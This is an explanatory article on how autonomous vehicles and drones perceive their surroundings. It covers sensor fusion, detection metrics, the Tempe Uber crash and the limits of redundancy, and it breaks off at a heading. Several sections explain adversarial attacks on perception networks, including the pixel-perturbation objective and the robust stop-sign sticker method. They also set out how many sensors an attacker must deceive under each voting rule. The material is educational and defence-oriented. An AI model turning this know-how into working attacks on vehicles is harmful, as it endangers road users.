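# Sensor fusion and adversarial examples: the limits of perception in autonomous vehicles and drones

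## How does a vehicle or drone perceive its surroundings, and what is an adversarial example?

Self-driving cars and many drones sense their surroundings with cameras, laser scanners, radar, satellite receivers and motion sensors. Neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, process much of the data. The perception system consists of the sensors and the software that turns their measurements into a list of objects, positions and speeds. Steering and braking depend on that list.

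Darkness, fog and dirt can impair a vehicle's or drone's perception, and people can also impair it deliberately. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or built on purpose to make a learned model make a mistake, such as a photograph with faint changes to its pixels or a road sign with a sticker on it.

### From sensor to brake

Engineers usually describe the driving software as a chain of stages. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving vehicles, divides it into perception, planning and control. Perception begins with detection, which finds and labels the objects in the latest data. Tracking then links detections from one moment to the next to estimate each object's speed and heading. Planning predicts where the objects will go and chooses a path, and control works the steering, throttle and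 brakes. Each stage uses the previous stage's output as if it were correct.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 is an unusually well-documented example of an error passing through this chain. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 45 miles per hour when a woman walked a bicycle across the road ahead. The car had one lidar (the laser scanner), eight radars and eleven cameras. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how the system labelled her and predicted her path.

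| Seconds before impact | Label, and the sensor behind it | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown (lidar) | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary |
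| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Fully in the car's way |

The label changes did damage because the tracking software discarded an object's past positions each time its label changed, and without them it could not tell that the object was moving sideways. The planner's data therefore repeatedly showed a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, motionless object or as traffic keeping to its own lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner chose to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard, a delay included because Uber's engineers worried about violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. It then began only a gentle slowdown, since the design did not allow hard braking merely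 to soften a collision it could no longer avoid. The human operator, who had been looking down, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car struck the woman at 39 miles per hour, and she died at the scene.

No sensor reported a fault, and the first detection came early enough for the car to stop. With 3.9 seconds left before impact, the car was still about 74 metres away. Braking within the system's limits, including the limit on how fast braking force could build up, would have stopped it in roughly 42 metres. According to the NTSB, Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

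Many perception errors have no such consequence. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces errors through the chain and counts one as reaching the planner only if it changes something the planner uses, such as whether an obstacle exists, where it is or what class it belongs to. Later stages may also correct an error, as when a tracker keeps following an object that the detector missed in one frame. In aircraft, too, later steps depend on earlier ones. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes a landing aid that finds the runway in a camera image, crops the image to it, locates the runway's corners and calculates the aircraft's position from them. If the crop cuts off part of the runway and leaves fewer than three corners visible, the position estimate becomes unreliable, however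 good the later steps are.

### What each sensor measures

A camera is cheap, gives the finest detail, and is the sensor that can read a sign or the colour of a traffic light. It records light but does not measure distance, so software has to estimate depth from geometry. Night, low sun, glare and raindrops on the lens degrade the image, and fog washes out contrast. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) includes these weaknesses in its catalogue of camera, lidar and radar faults.

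Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, producing a cloud of 3D points. A timing error of a billionth of a second shifts a point by about 15 centimetres. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. But fog, rain and snow scatter the pulses, mud on the window blocks them, and stray pulses from another car's lidar can add structured noise. The cloud is also sparse, with gaps between scan layers. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on camera-based driving, lists dark and mirror-like objects among those that lidar detects poorly.

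Radar sends out radio waves and uses their echoes to measure an object's range and angle. The shift in the echo's frequency shows how fast the object is approaching or receding. Darkness and bad weather have little effect on radar, but its coarse resolution makes it hard to identify an object or to separate two that are close together. Metal returns a strong echo, while wood is nearly transparent to radar. Among many reflecting surfaces, indirect echoes create "ghost" targets where there is no object. Possenti and colleagues add that dirt on the radar's cover weakens the signal, so the claim that radar works in all weather needs some qualification.

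Satellite positioning (GNSS), of which GPS is one system, gives a position on the globe, which none of these instruments can do by itself. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial receivers are accurate to within a metre, and that correction services can bring this down to centimetres. The receiver needs a clear view of the sky because tall buildings block some signals and reflect others, and it cannot compute a position on its own with fewer than four satellites in view.

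Motion sensors fill such gaps. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) senses acceleration and rotation, and in a car an odometer counts wheel turns. Neither depends on light, weather or any outside signal, but their errors accumulate. The software integrates acceleration twice to get position, so a constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, produces a position error of 18 metres after one minute. Drones often rely heavily on GNSS and an IMU, or estimate their motion from successive camera images, and many have a simpler set of sensors than a self-driving car.

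Since the sensors fail under different conditions, designers combine their data into one estimate of the surroundings, a practice known as sensor fusion.

### What a detector reports, and how researchers score it

A detector is the neural network that finds and labels objects in sensor data. For each object, it outputs a box, a class label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A typical image detector first produces thousands of overlapping candidate boxes. A clean-up step keeps the most confident box in each cluster, and a threshold then removes boxes that score too low. A lower threshold misses fewer real objects but lets through more false detections. The confidence score is not a true probability. Zouzou and colleagues warn that it often overstates or understates the real uncertainty and carries no statistical guarantee.

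Researchers grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by human annotators. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and matches a true box closely enough. Researchers usually measure the match by overlap, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. They then calculate precision, the share of reported objects that are real, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector reported.

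Average precision combines precision and recall into one number without relying on a single confidence threshold. Suppose a scene contains four pedestrians and the detector reports four boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the boxes are correct, correct, false and correct, so the detector misses one pedestrian. Going down the ranking, recall rises from a quarter to a half and then to three quarters. Precision is 1 for the first two boxes, falls to two thirds at the third and rises to three quarters at the fourth. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. With the usual smoothing, precision is 1 for the first half of the pedestrians, 0.75 for the next quarter and 0 for the one the detector missed, which gives an average precision of about 0.69. The mean over all classes is mAP, the figure that most detection papers report.

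Driving research often uses a variant from *nuScenes* (2019), a public collection of camera, lidar and radar recordings. It matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground and averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. It uses centre distance because, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains, lidar points are often too sparse to estimate an object's exact extent. The loosest limit, 4 metres, is nearly the width of a lane on the road in Tempe.

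These scores are a poor measure of danger. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticizes them for treating all errors equally, regardless of how the planner would have to respond to each one. For pedestrians and cyclists, a miss is usually worse than a false alarm, which is why *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) also reports misses and false alarms at one fixed threshold. The problem is more serious for attacks, because an attacker needs only one failure in one place, which barely changes an average over thousands of ordinary scenes.

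### Small changes that add up

In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that image classifiers with excellent test results fail on pictures that differ only slightly from ones they classify correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then offered a simple account of why. Write x for the input, y for its correct label and J for the model's loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The worst change η within a limit ε is the one that solves

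maximise J(x + η, y), subject to |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The attacker can change each pixel's value by at most ε and looks for the combination of changes that does the most harm.

A simple model shows how tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large error. The detector multiplies each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It reports a pedestrian whenever this score is above zero. The image has 10,000 pixels, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes each pixel's brightness by 0.01, less than three of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image, always in the direction that lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1.0. A score of 0.6 becomes −0.4, so the detector no longer reports the pedestrian.

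In general, the score shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays fixed. Random noise shifts the score much less because the increases and decreases it causes mostly cancel. If each of the 10,000 pixels moved by 0.01 in a random direction, the typical shift would be about 0.01, a hundredth of the deliberate one. A system can therefore pass every test with noisy images and still fail on a change of the same size that was computed to shift the score.

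Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. The attack raised a linear model's error rate in telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. In both tests, pixels could change by up to a quarter of the full brightness range, which is a large limit, though a person can still read such digits easily. On photographs, a change about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to alter a network's answer.

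The linear account is incomplete for real networks. It assumes that a network behaves almost like a weighted sum near an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that original and altered inputs lay in different linear regions, and that the networks were less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Many small, coordinated changes can still add up to a large effect, and the attack works whether or not the linear account is complete.

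### Weather, altered data, objects and false signals

Four different things can make a perception system wrong, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

Fog, glare, a dirty lens or a worn laser reduces the quality of the data, but nobody designs these conditions to exploit the detector's weaknesses. Engineers can therefore drive in such conditions and estimate how often failures occur.

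A digital change alters the numbers after the sensor has recorded them, as in the pixel example above. In practice, this requires access to the data inside the vehicle. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, mentions one design that intercepts camera images before the operating system processes them. Far more often, the change exists only in a researcher's dataset. Such an experiment shows that the model has a weakness, but not whether anyone at the roadside could exploit it.

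An attacker can cause a perception error without access to the vehicle by using a physical object or pattern, such as a printed patch, a sticker on a sign or an odd shape on a car's roof. The sensor measures the object correctly, but the learned model's output is wrong. The object or pattern has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. A limit of 0.01 per pixel no longer applies, because a sticker may completely change a small area of the image.

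A spoofed signal is false laser light, radio waves or satellite transmissions sent into the sensor, which makes the measurement itself wrong. Jamming drowns out the true signal and leaves the vehicle with no usable measurement. The categories are not perfectly distinct. Khan and colleagues class an image projected onto a traffic sign as signal spoofing, although a camera records it much as it would a painted pattern.

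### What an attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can calculate which change does the most harm. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model, but can feed in inputs and watch the outputs, or build an adversarial example against a different model, since such examples often transfer from one model to another. In the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, examples made with a differently trained network still caused a 40.9% error rate on the original kind of network, a little under half the rate for examples made against that network directly. Keeping a model's design secret therefore gives only limited protection. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the architecture but not the weights. Among the studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, black-box attacks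 mostly target cameras, while attacks on lidar and radar tend to assume white-box knowledge. A high success rate against lidar may therefore depend on an unusually well-informed attacker.

The attacks that matter most on the road are hiding attacks, which make a real object go undetected, and appearing attacks, which make the system detect a false one. Other attacks change an object's label, turning one traffic sign into another, or move its bounding box so that the tracker predicts the wrong path. A hiding attack may only need to push a confidence score below the detector's threshold, and the car will then probably not brake. An appearing attack pushes a score above the threshold, and the car may brake hard for nothing, with traffic behind it. Guarding against one of these errors can worsen the other. For example, Uber's system paused for one second before braking as a precaution against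 false obstacles, but the obstacle in Tempe was real.

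## Why combine several sensors, and what does redundancy protect against?

Designers combine sensors partly because no single instrument measures everything a vehicle needs. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance poorly, while radar usually does the reverse, so engineers call the two complementary. Suppose a cyclist is about 50 metres ahead. The camera's typical error is 0.1 degrees in direction, or about 9 centimetres to the side at that range, and 4 metres in distance. The radar's is 2 degrees in direction, or about 1.7 metres to the side, and 1 metre in distance. Software that takes the direction from the camera and the distance from the radar locates the cyclist more accurately than either sensor could alone.

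Fusion can also provide redundancy, where one sensor does the job of another that has failed. If glare blinds the camera, lidar may still detect the cyclist. This works only where the sensors can detect the same things. Only a camera can read a traffic light, so a car with one forward camera has no backup for that task, even if it carries a dozen sensors of other kinds.

### How a fused estimate weighs its readings

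When two sensors measure the same quantity, the standard way to combine them is a weighted average in which the more precise sensor counts for more. If the readings are x₁ and x₂, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ (the typical sizes of their errors), the fused estimate is

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

These weights minimize the typical error of the result if both sensors are right on average, their errors are independent and their stated uncertainties are correct.

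Suppose a camera measures a car's distance as 52 metres with a standard deviation of 4 metres, and a radar measures it as 48 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Each reading is weighted by the inverse of its variance, so the camera's weight is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the radar's is 1. The fused distance is (0.0625 × 52 + 1 × 48) / 1.0625, which is about 48.2 metres. Its standard deviation is 1/√1.0625, or 0.97 metres, slightly lower than the radar's.

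If an attacker makes the radar read 70 metres without changing its stated uncertainty, the fused estimate becomes 68.9 metres, so the car ahead seems about 21 metres farther away than before. The fused standard deviation is still 0.97 metres, because it depends only on the sensors' stated uncertainties. The planner therefore receives a badly wrong distance marked as accurate to about a metre.

The camera and radar readings now differ by 18 metres, when the standard deviation of their difference should be only √(4² + 1²), or about 4.1 metres. Software can detect a gap that large and reject the readings. But a false radar reading of 60 metres would be within two standard deviations of the camera's, and it would still pull the estimate to 59.5 metres. Even when the gap is plainly too large, software cannot tell from the gap alone which sensor is wrong.

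The same weighting works over time. A tracker can treat its prediction of an object's position as another reading, with its own uncertainty, and average it with the new measurement. The Kalman filter, the usual tool for this, is based on that idea. Khan and colleagues describe vehicles using a variant of it to combine satellite positions with data from motion sensors. Because the predictions depend on earlier readings, a false reading that persists for several steps also shifts the predictions the software uses to judge later readings.

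### Early, feature-level and late fusion

A weighted average needs two finished measurements of the same thing. Camera images and lidar points are not in that form, so designers have to choose how much to process each sensor's data before the software combines it.

Early fusion combines the raw data. The software takes each lidar point p, converts it into the camera's coordinates and works out which pixel it falls on:

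(X, Y, Z) = R·p + t,  u = f·X/Z + u₀,  v = f·Y/Z + v₀.

The rotation R and the shift t describe how the lidar and the camera sit relative to each other. Z is the point's distance in front of the camera, f is the focal length in pixels, and (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image. Once the software finds the pixel (u, v), it can attach the pixel's colour to the point, or the point's depth to the pixel, and pass the combined data to one network. Engineers measure R, t and f beforehand, which is called calibration.

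Small calibration errors can match lidar points to the wrong part of the camera image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian half a metre wide at 50 metres appears 10 pixels wide. If the lidar has turned by half a degree since calibration, its points land about 9 pixels to one side, so most of those that hit the pedestrian take their colour from the background. Possenti and colleagues list vibration and temperature changes among the causes of calibration drift. Timing errors do similar harm, since a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 1.5 metres during a delay of a twentieth of a second.

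In feature-level fusion, each sensor has its own network, and the software combines the networks' internal features before anything decides what is an object. BEVFusion, a widely used design, does this on a map of the surroundings seen from above. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, describe the steps:

1. An image network turns each camera picture into a grid of features, which are numbers that encode shapes and textures.
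2. For each position in the grid, the network estimates how probable each of a series of distances is. It spreads the feature along the camera's line of sight in proportion to those probabilities.
3. A second network divides the lidar cloud into small 3D cells and computes features for each cell.
4. The software adds up each set of features vertically, which gives two maps on the same ground grid.
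5. It stacks the maps, and a further network combines them and corrects some of the misalignment between them.
6. The final layers report each object's centre, size, orientation and speed.

In late fusion, separate camera and lidar detectors each produce a list of boxes, and the software then combines the lists. It projects each 3D lidar box into the image and treats it as the same object as a camera box if the two overlap by more than a set amount. Engineers can test or replace each detector separately, and a garbled image cannot affect the lidar network. However, late fusion loses information. If fog lowers the confidence score for a pedestrian to 0.4 in both detectors and each has a threshold of 0.5, both discard the box before matching, although a network that received both sets of features might have found the pedestrian.

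Early and feature-level fusion suit complementary sensors well because faint evidence from one sensor can support faint evidence from another. Late fusion loses some of this benefit, but its channels can work alone, which redundancy requires.

### What fusion adds when a sensor is blocked

Kumar and colleagues measured both benefits on the nuScenes recordings. They tested a BEVFusion model trained on ordinary data, without retraining it, on camera images with blurred patches shaped like real dirt on a lens, and on lidar clouds with 90% of the points removed at random. The scores below are mAP, in percent.

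| Sensors in use | Both clear | Camera obscured | 90% of lidar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 35.6 | 20.9 | n/a |
| Lidar only | 64.7 | n/a | 34.1 |
| Camera and lidar | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

Adding cameras to lidar raised the score by 3.8 points when both sensors were clear and by 16 when most of the lidar data points were missing, so in this test the cameras helped far more as a backup than as a complement. Lidar alone still scored 56.9 after losing 60% of its data points, and its score fell steeply only when the loss exceeded about 70%.

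The test obscured one sensor at a time, which is the most favourable case for fusion. Real fog affects cameras and lidar together, and it weakens distant lidar returns more than near ones instead of thinning the point cloud evenly. The camera-only score comes from one model's camera branch, so it does not show how well a detector designed for cameras alone could do.

Results from recordings made in real bad weather are less clear-cut. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, used K-Radar, a public dataset with camera, lidar and 4D radar, which measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. They scored how well several fusion networks, including CRN and L4DR in the table, located cars on the ground plane, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half.

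| Network and sensors | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRN: camera, radar | 39.9 | 66.3 | 40.0 | 32.4 | 40.4 |
| CRN: camera, lidar, radar | 71.1 | 87.1 | 67.1 | 44.3 | 49.1 |
| L4DR: lidar, radar | 76.8 | 89.7 | 78.2 | 59.3 | 53.8 |
| L4DR: camera, lidar, radar, using RAF | 82.0 | 93.9 | 82.6 | 63.0 | 60.4 |

Scores can be compared fairly down a column but not along a row, because each kind of weather comes from different drives, with different traffic and roads. The high scores in fog therefore do not mean that fog helps. Adding lidar to CRN gained 31 points in normal weather but only 12 in sleet and 9 in heavy snow. Lidar still helped in the worst conditions, but it was weakest as a backup when the car most needed one.

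An extra sensor can make detection worse. Park and colleagues sorted the recordings by how much of the camera's view was blocked. They added a camera to two networks that had used only lidar and radar, L4DR and 3D-LRF, and trained each combined network in the ordinary way. Both networks improved when the view was clear. When snow, rain or fog covered the whole image, the camera added only noise, and L4DR's score fell from 59.0 to 55.6 and 3D-LRF's from 38.8 to 25.4.

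Their remedy, RAF, estimates how reliable each part of the image is and reduces the influence of the unreliable parts. It learns to do this from drives that people have labelled as clear or blocked, by comparing the camera's features with those from lidar and radar at the same place. With the view fully blocked, RAF restored L4DR's score to 59.0 and 3D-LRF's to 38.4, almost exactly what they scored without a camera. When Park and colleagues had the network learn the weights without the labels, L4DR's overall score fell below that of plain fusion. RAF also learned from images blocked by weather, so it may not recognise a sharp image of a deceptive sign as unreliable.

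Both studies measure detection in recorded data. Their results don't show how often a car would have crashed, for the same reasons that mAP is a poor measure of danger.

### When failures share a cause

The usual argument for redundancy is that independent failures rarely coincide. If two detectors each miss 1 object in 1,000 and their misses are independent, the probability that both miss the same object is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

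If two detectors each miss 1 object in 1,000, and 5% of each one's misses come from a cause that affects both, that cause alone makes both miss 1 object in 20,000 (0.05 × 0.001). Coincidence adds only about 1 in a million, so the pair fails about 50 times as often as it would if all misses were independent. Better detectors also help less than expected. If each missed only 1 object in 10,000, coincidental joint misses would become a hundred times rarer, but shared ones would become only ten times rarer.

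Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general rule. If each detector misses a share p of objects, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always miss together), then

joint miss rate ≈ ρp + p².

When p is small, the first term dominates unless ρ is about as small as p. For two detectors that each miss 1 object in 1,000, independence is a good approximation only if the correlation is well below 0.001.

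To see what correlations occur in practice, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Giving the two networks different designs made almost no difference. Training them on separate data helped most, lowering the correlation for letters from 0.71 to 0.58. At a correlation of 0.57, two detectors that each miss 1 object in 1,000 would miss the same object about 1 time in 1,750, so adding the second detector would cut misses by less than half.

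These networks were wrong on roughly 9% to 34% of the images, all drawn from simple collections, so the correlations may not hold for the rare misses of a good vehicle detector. Both networks in each pair also received the same images. In a further experiment, networks given views of 3D digits from different directions had less correlated errors, though still not independent ones. A camera and a radar differ much more than two views of a digit, and Gottschalk and colleagues say their findings do not carry over directly. The experiments do show that separately built networks can fail together, so independent errors should not be assumed without evidence.

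Under the most favourable assumptions considered, proving directly that perception is safe enough would take 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames. With two independent systems, each good enough to detect other road users on its own, the number drops to about 52 million. A correlation of just 0.01 between the systems raises it to 37 billion, and showing that the correlation is low enough to ignore takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. A single network that receives all the sensors' data cannot reduce the amount of testing this way, because it has no separate channels to test.

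Fog weakens both cameras and lidar in a vehicle, but causes outside the sensors' physics, such as a wrong clock, a bent mounting bracket or a software fault, can also affect several sensors at once. Possenti and colleagues include combined faults in their catalogue, such as lidar that has drifted out of alignment just as fog thins its returns. They also point out that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it, so a car may go on driving normally with no working backup. In Tempe, radar and lidar both detected the woman with the bicycle, but the single tracker that processed their detections kept discarding her history.

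This arithmetic applies even less well to deliberate deception. The one-in-a-million figure describes failures that coincide by chance, but an attacker who can affect both sensors can cause them to fail together.

### Accepting one detection or requiring two

A car with redundant sensors needs a rule for when they disagree. With two sensors, it can act when either one detects an object, or only when both do. With three or more, it can require a majority. Suppose each sensor misses 1 in 1,000 real objects and reports an object in 1 of every 1,000 empty scenes, and all errors are independent.

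| Rule | Real objects missed | False alarms in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two sensors, accept either | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 500 |
| Two sensors, require both | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three sensors, require two | About 1 in 333,000 | About 1 in 333,000 |

When a system with two sensors accepts a detection from either one, misses become a thousand times rarer, but false alarms double. Requiring both sensors to agree makes false alarms a thousand times rarer and doubles the misses. Reducing both kinds of error together requires a third sensor that can detect the same objects as the other two.

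The rule also determines how many sensors an attacker must deceive. If the car accepts a detection from either of two sensors, an attacker can make a false object appear by deceiving one, but must deceive both to hide a real object. If the car requires both sensors to agree, deceiving one is enough to hide an object. With a two-out-of-three rule, the attacker must deceive two sensors for either attack.

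Real systems seldom use one rule for every response. A designer might let either sensor trigger gentle braking but require both to detect a hazard before an emergency stop, because a false alarm does far more harm when it causes an emergency stop. The emergency stop would still depend on the sensor that is easier to blind.

### How many deceived sensors can a system outvote?

Majority voting has a mathematical limit. Keith Marzullo's *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (1990) treats each reading as an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is working. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, the true value lies in at least n − f of the intervals. The method reports the range from the smallest to the largest value that lies in at least that many intervals.

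Suppose the camera's interval for the distance to a car is 44 to 60 metres, the lidar's is 48.5 to 49.5, and a deceived radar's is 68 to 72. If at most one sensor is wrong, the true distance must lie in at least two of the intervals. Only the camera's and lidar's intervals overlap, from 48.5 to 49.5 metres, so the false radar reading has no effect. Without the lidar, the true distance could lie in either remaining interval, so the result runs from 44 to 72 metres, which is nearly useless for deciding when to brake. Once half or more of the sensors may be wrong, the range can grow without limit.

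Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, study the same problem for a system that changes over time. Their model is

x(t+1) = A·x(t),  y(t) = C·x(t) + e(t).

Here x is the true state, such as positions and speeds, and the matrix A describes how it changes from one step to the next. The vector y holds the readings of p sensors, and C describes what each sensor measures. The attack e is zero for unattacked sensors and can take any value for the others. The set of attacked sensors is fixed but unknown.

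Software can always recover the true state despite q attacked sensors if and only if any two different states would produce different readings in more than 2q sensors over the period observed. To see why, suppose that two states differ in the readings of only 2q sensors. If the first state is true, an attacker who controls q of those sensors can make them match the second. The same readings would appear if the second state were true and the attacker had made the other q sensors match the first, so no algorithm can tell which state is true.

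So q must be less than half of p. A system with three sensors can tolerate one deceived sensor, and a system with five can tolerate two, but a system with two can't tolerate any. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems of this kind reach this limit once the software has as many rounds of readings as the state has variables. Repeated readings help because two readings from a position sensor also reveal speed. The ideal method looks for the smallest set of attacked sensors that would explain the data, but no known method does this quickly in every case. A faster substitute works only under stricter conditions.

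Cameras and lidar fit the model imperfectly. To tolerate q deceived sensors, each difference that matters has to show up in more than 2q sensors, so tolerating one takes at least three that detect that difference. All of a car's sensors may respond to a lorry ahead, but only its cameras respond to a traffic light changing from green to red, so adding lidars or radars can't help correct a deceived camera's reading of the light.

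Shared software also makes it harder to count how many independent sensors a system has. If one network processes the images from six cameras, a pattern that deceives the network may deceive it in every image that shows the pattern, in which case six cameras protect against that attack no better than one. Attacks on fused systems can also use an oddly shaped object to deceive the networks without corrupting any sensor.

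The theory also deals with numerical readings, whereas perception produces labels and boxes. If lidar detects nothing 150 metres ahead, the road may be empty or an object may return too few points to detect, so the lack of a detection does not clearly contradict a camera that reports an object there. The rule that fewer than half the channels can be compromised is still a useful warning, because a design with two channels cannot in general outvote a deceived one, and adding a third does not guarantee that it can.

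### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor?

These trade-offs are behind the industry's best-known disagreement. *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* (Weißenberg, 2026) contrasts Tesla, which relies on cameras alone, with Waymo and most other manufacturers, which combine several types of sensor. Tesla began removing radar from its new cars in 2021, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar a "fool's errand" (Carscoops, *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand*, 2026).

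In a post on X in August 2025, Musk argued that lidar and radar make driving less safe because they can disagree with the cameras, and asked which should win when they do. This is a fair question because, as the voting limit shows, it has no general answer with two sensors and no other information. The K-Radar results confirm that adding a sensor can reduce accuracy if the network weights it badly.

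Removing the second sensor does not correct the first, though. In a car with only cameras, the planner receives a wrong distance estimate with no radar or lidar reading to check it against. Software can still compare overlapping cameras and successive images, but glare, darkness or fog may affect all of these at once. US regulators have investigated crashes involving Tesla's driving software in poor visibility. RAF also shows that conflict between sensors is partly an engineering problem, since better weighting recovered nearly all the accuracy lost when a camera was blocked.

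Waymo maintains that cameras alone are not safe enough. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues that camera-only systems reach their limits well before a car could operate with nobody at the wheel, according to *Musk a qualifié le lidar de « quête vaine »*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. He points out that each type of sensor supplies different information, which is largely an argument for complementary sensors. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Waymo also rejects the idea of gradually turning driver assistance into full self-driving, which it calls a "false summit".

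Waymo has nevertheless reduced its sensor count, while keeping all three types of sensor. Its sixth-generation system, presented in 2024, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, down from 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars in the previous generation. That fits the idea that sensors of the same type share causes of failure, so another camera adds less protection than a different kind of sensor.

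Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, has emphasized redundancy more. Its engineers argued in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) that cameras, radar and lidar fail for such different reasons that their errors are nearly independent. The company later described a design called True Redundancy, in which one subsystem perceives the road with cameras alone and another with radar and lidar. Engineers can then test each subsystem separately, which would take far less driving than testing the whole system. Volkswagen's ID. Buzz AD, a driverless van that uses Mobileye's technology, has 13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars, according to the carmaker's 2025 announcement.

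The protection Mobileye's separation provides depends on how independent the errors are. The physical argument for independence is stronger for cameras and radar than for cameras and lidar, because cameras and lidar both lose range in fog. It also gives little reason to expect independent errors after sensing, for example when an unusual vehicle is new to both networks. Weißenberg finds that neither camera-only cars nor those with several types of sensor reliably recognise exceptional scenes.

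## How can a single camera, lidar or radar be deceived?

An attacker usually deceives a camera by changing something in the scene, such as a road sign. With lidar and radar, the attacker more often sends a false signal into the sensor. Even a perfect detector would then miss a real object or report one that does not exist.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The tiny pixel changes that fool image classifiers on a computer rarely survive on the road. A camera may not register them, a printer cannot reproduce every colour, and the sign's size, angle and brightness in the image change as a car approaches. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, dealt with this by computing one pattern for many views of the same sign. They looked for the pattern δ that minimises

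λ·‖M·δ‖ + P(δ) + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*).

Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign. Some are photographs taken at various distances, angles and light levels, and others are variations generated by software. The mask M confines the pattern to chosen patches of the sign, and Tᵢ turns and scales it to match each picture. The classifier is f, and J measures how far its output is from y*, the label the attacker wants. Because the formula averages J over all the pictures, a pattern that works from only one angle scores badly. The other two terms penalise patterns that are conspicuous or use colours a printer cannot reproduce.

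The resulting black and white stickers made a classifier of US road signs label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45". The classifier gave that label from all 15 fixed camera positions, at distances of up to 12 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees. In video from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, it did so in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Without the stickers, it read the same sign correctly in every frame. A pattern that succeeds this often would usually still fool a car that took a majority vote over several frames before acting.

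The attack was easier than a real one would be. Eykholt and colleagues knew the classifier's weights and cropped the sign out of each image by hand. With a partly random crop, the success rate fell to 70%. In a car, a detector has to find the sign first. Other researchers reported in 2017 that altered signs did not fool the detectors of the time, but Eykholt and colleagues say an improved version of their method later did.

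The method still works to some extent on newer networks. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test with two printed bars that covered about 19% of a speed limit sign. Four networks, each given photographs from four distances, read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. After training to make them more robust, they read it correctly in 12 of 16. The sample is small, and the camera was never more than 4.6 metres away. But the patterns came from attacks on different models, so an attacker who knew the network's weights might do better.

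### Whole signs, distance and projected light

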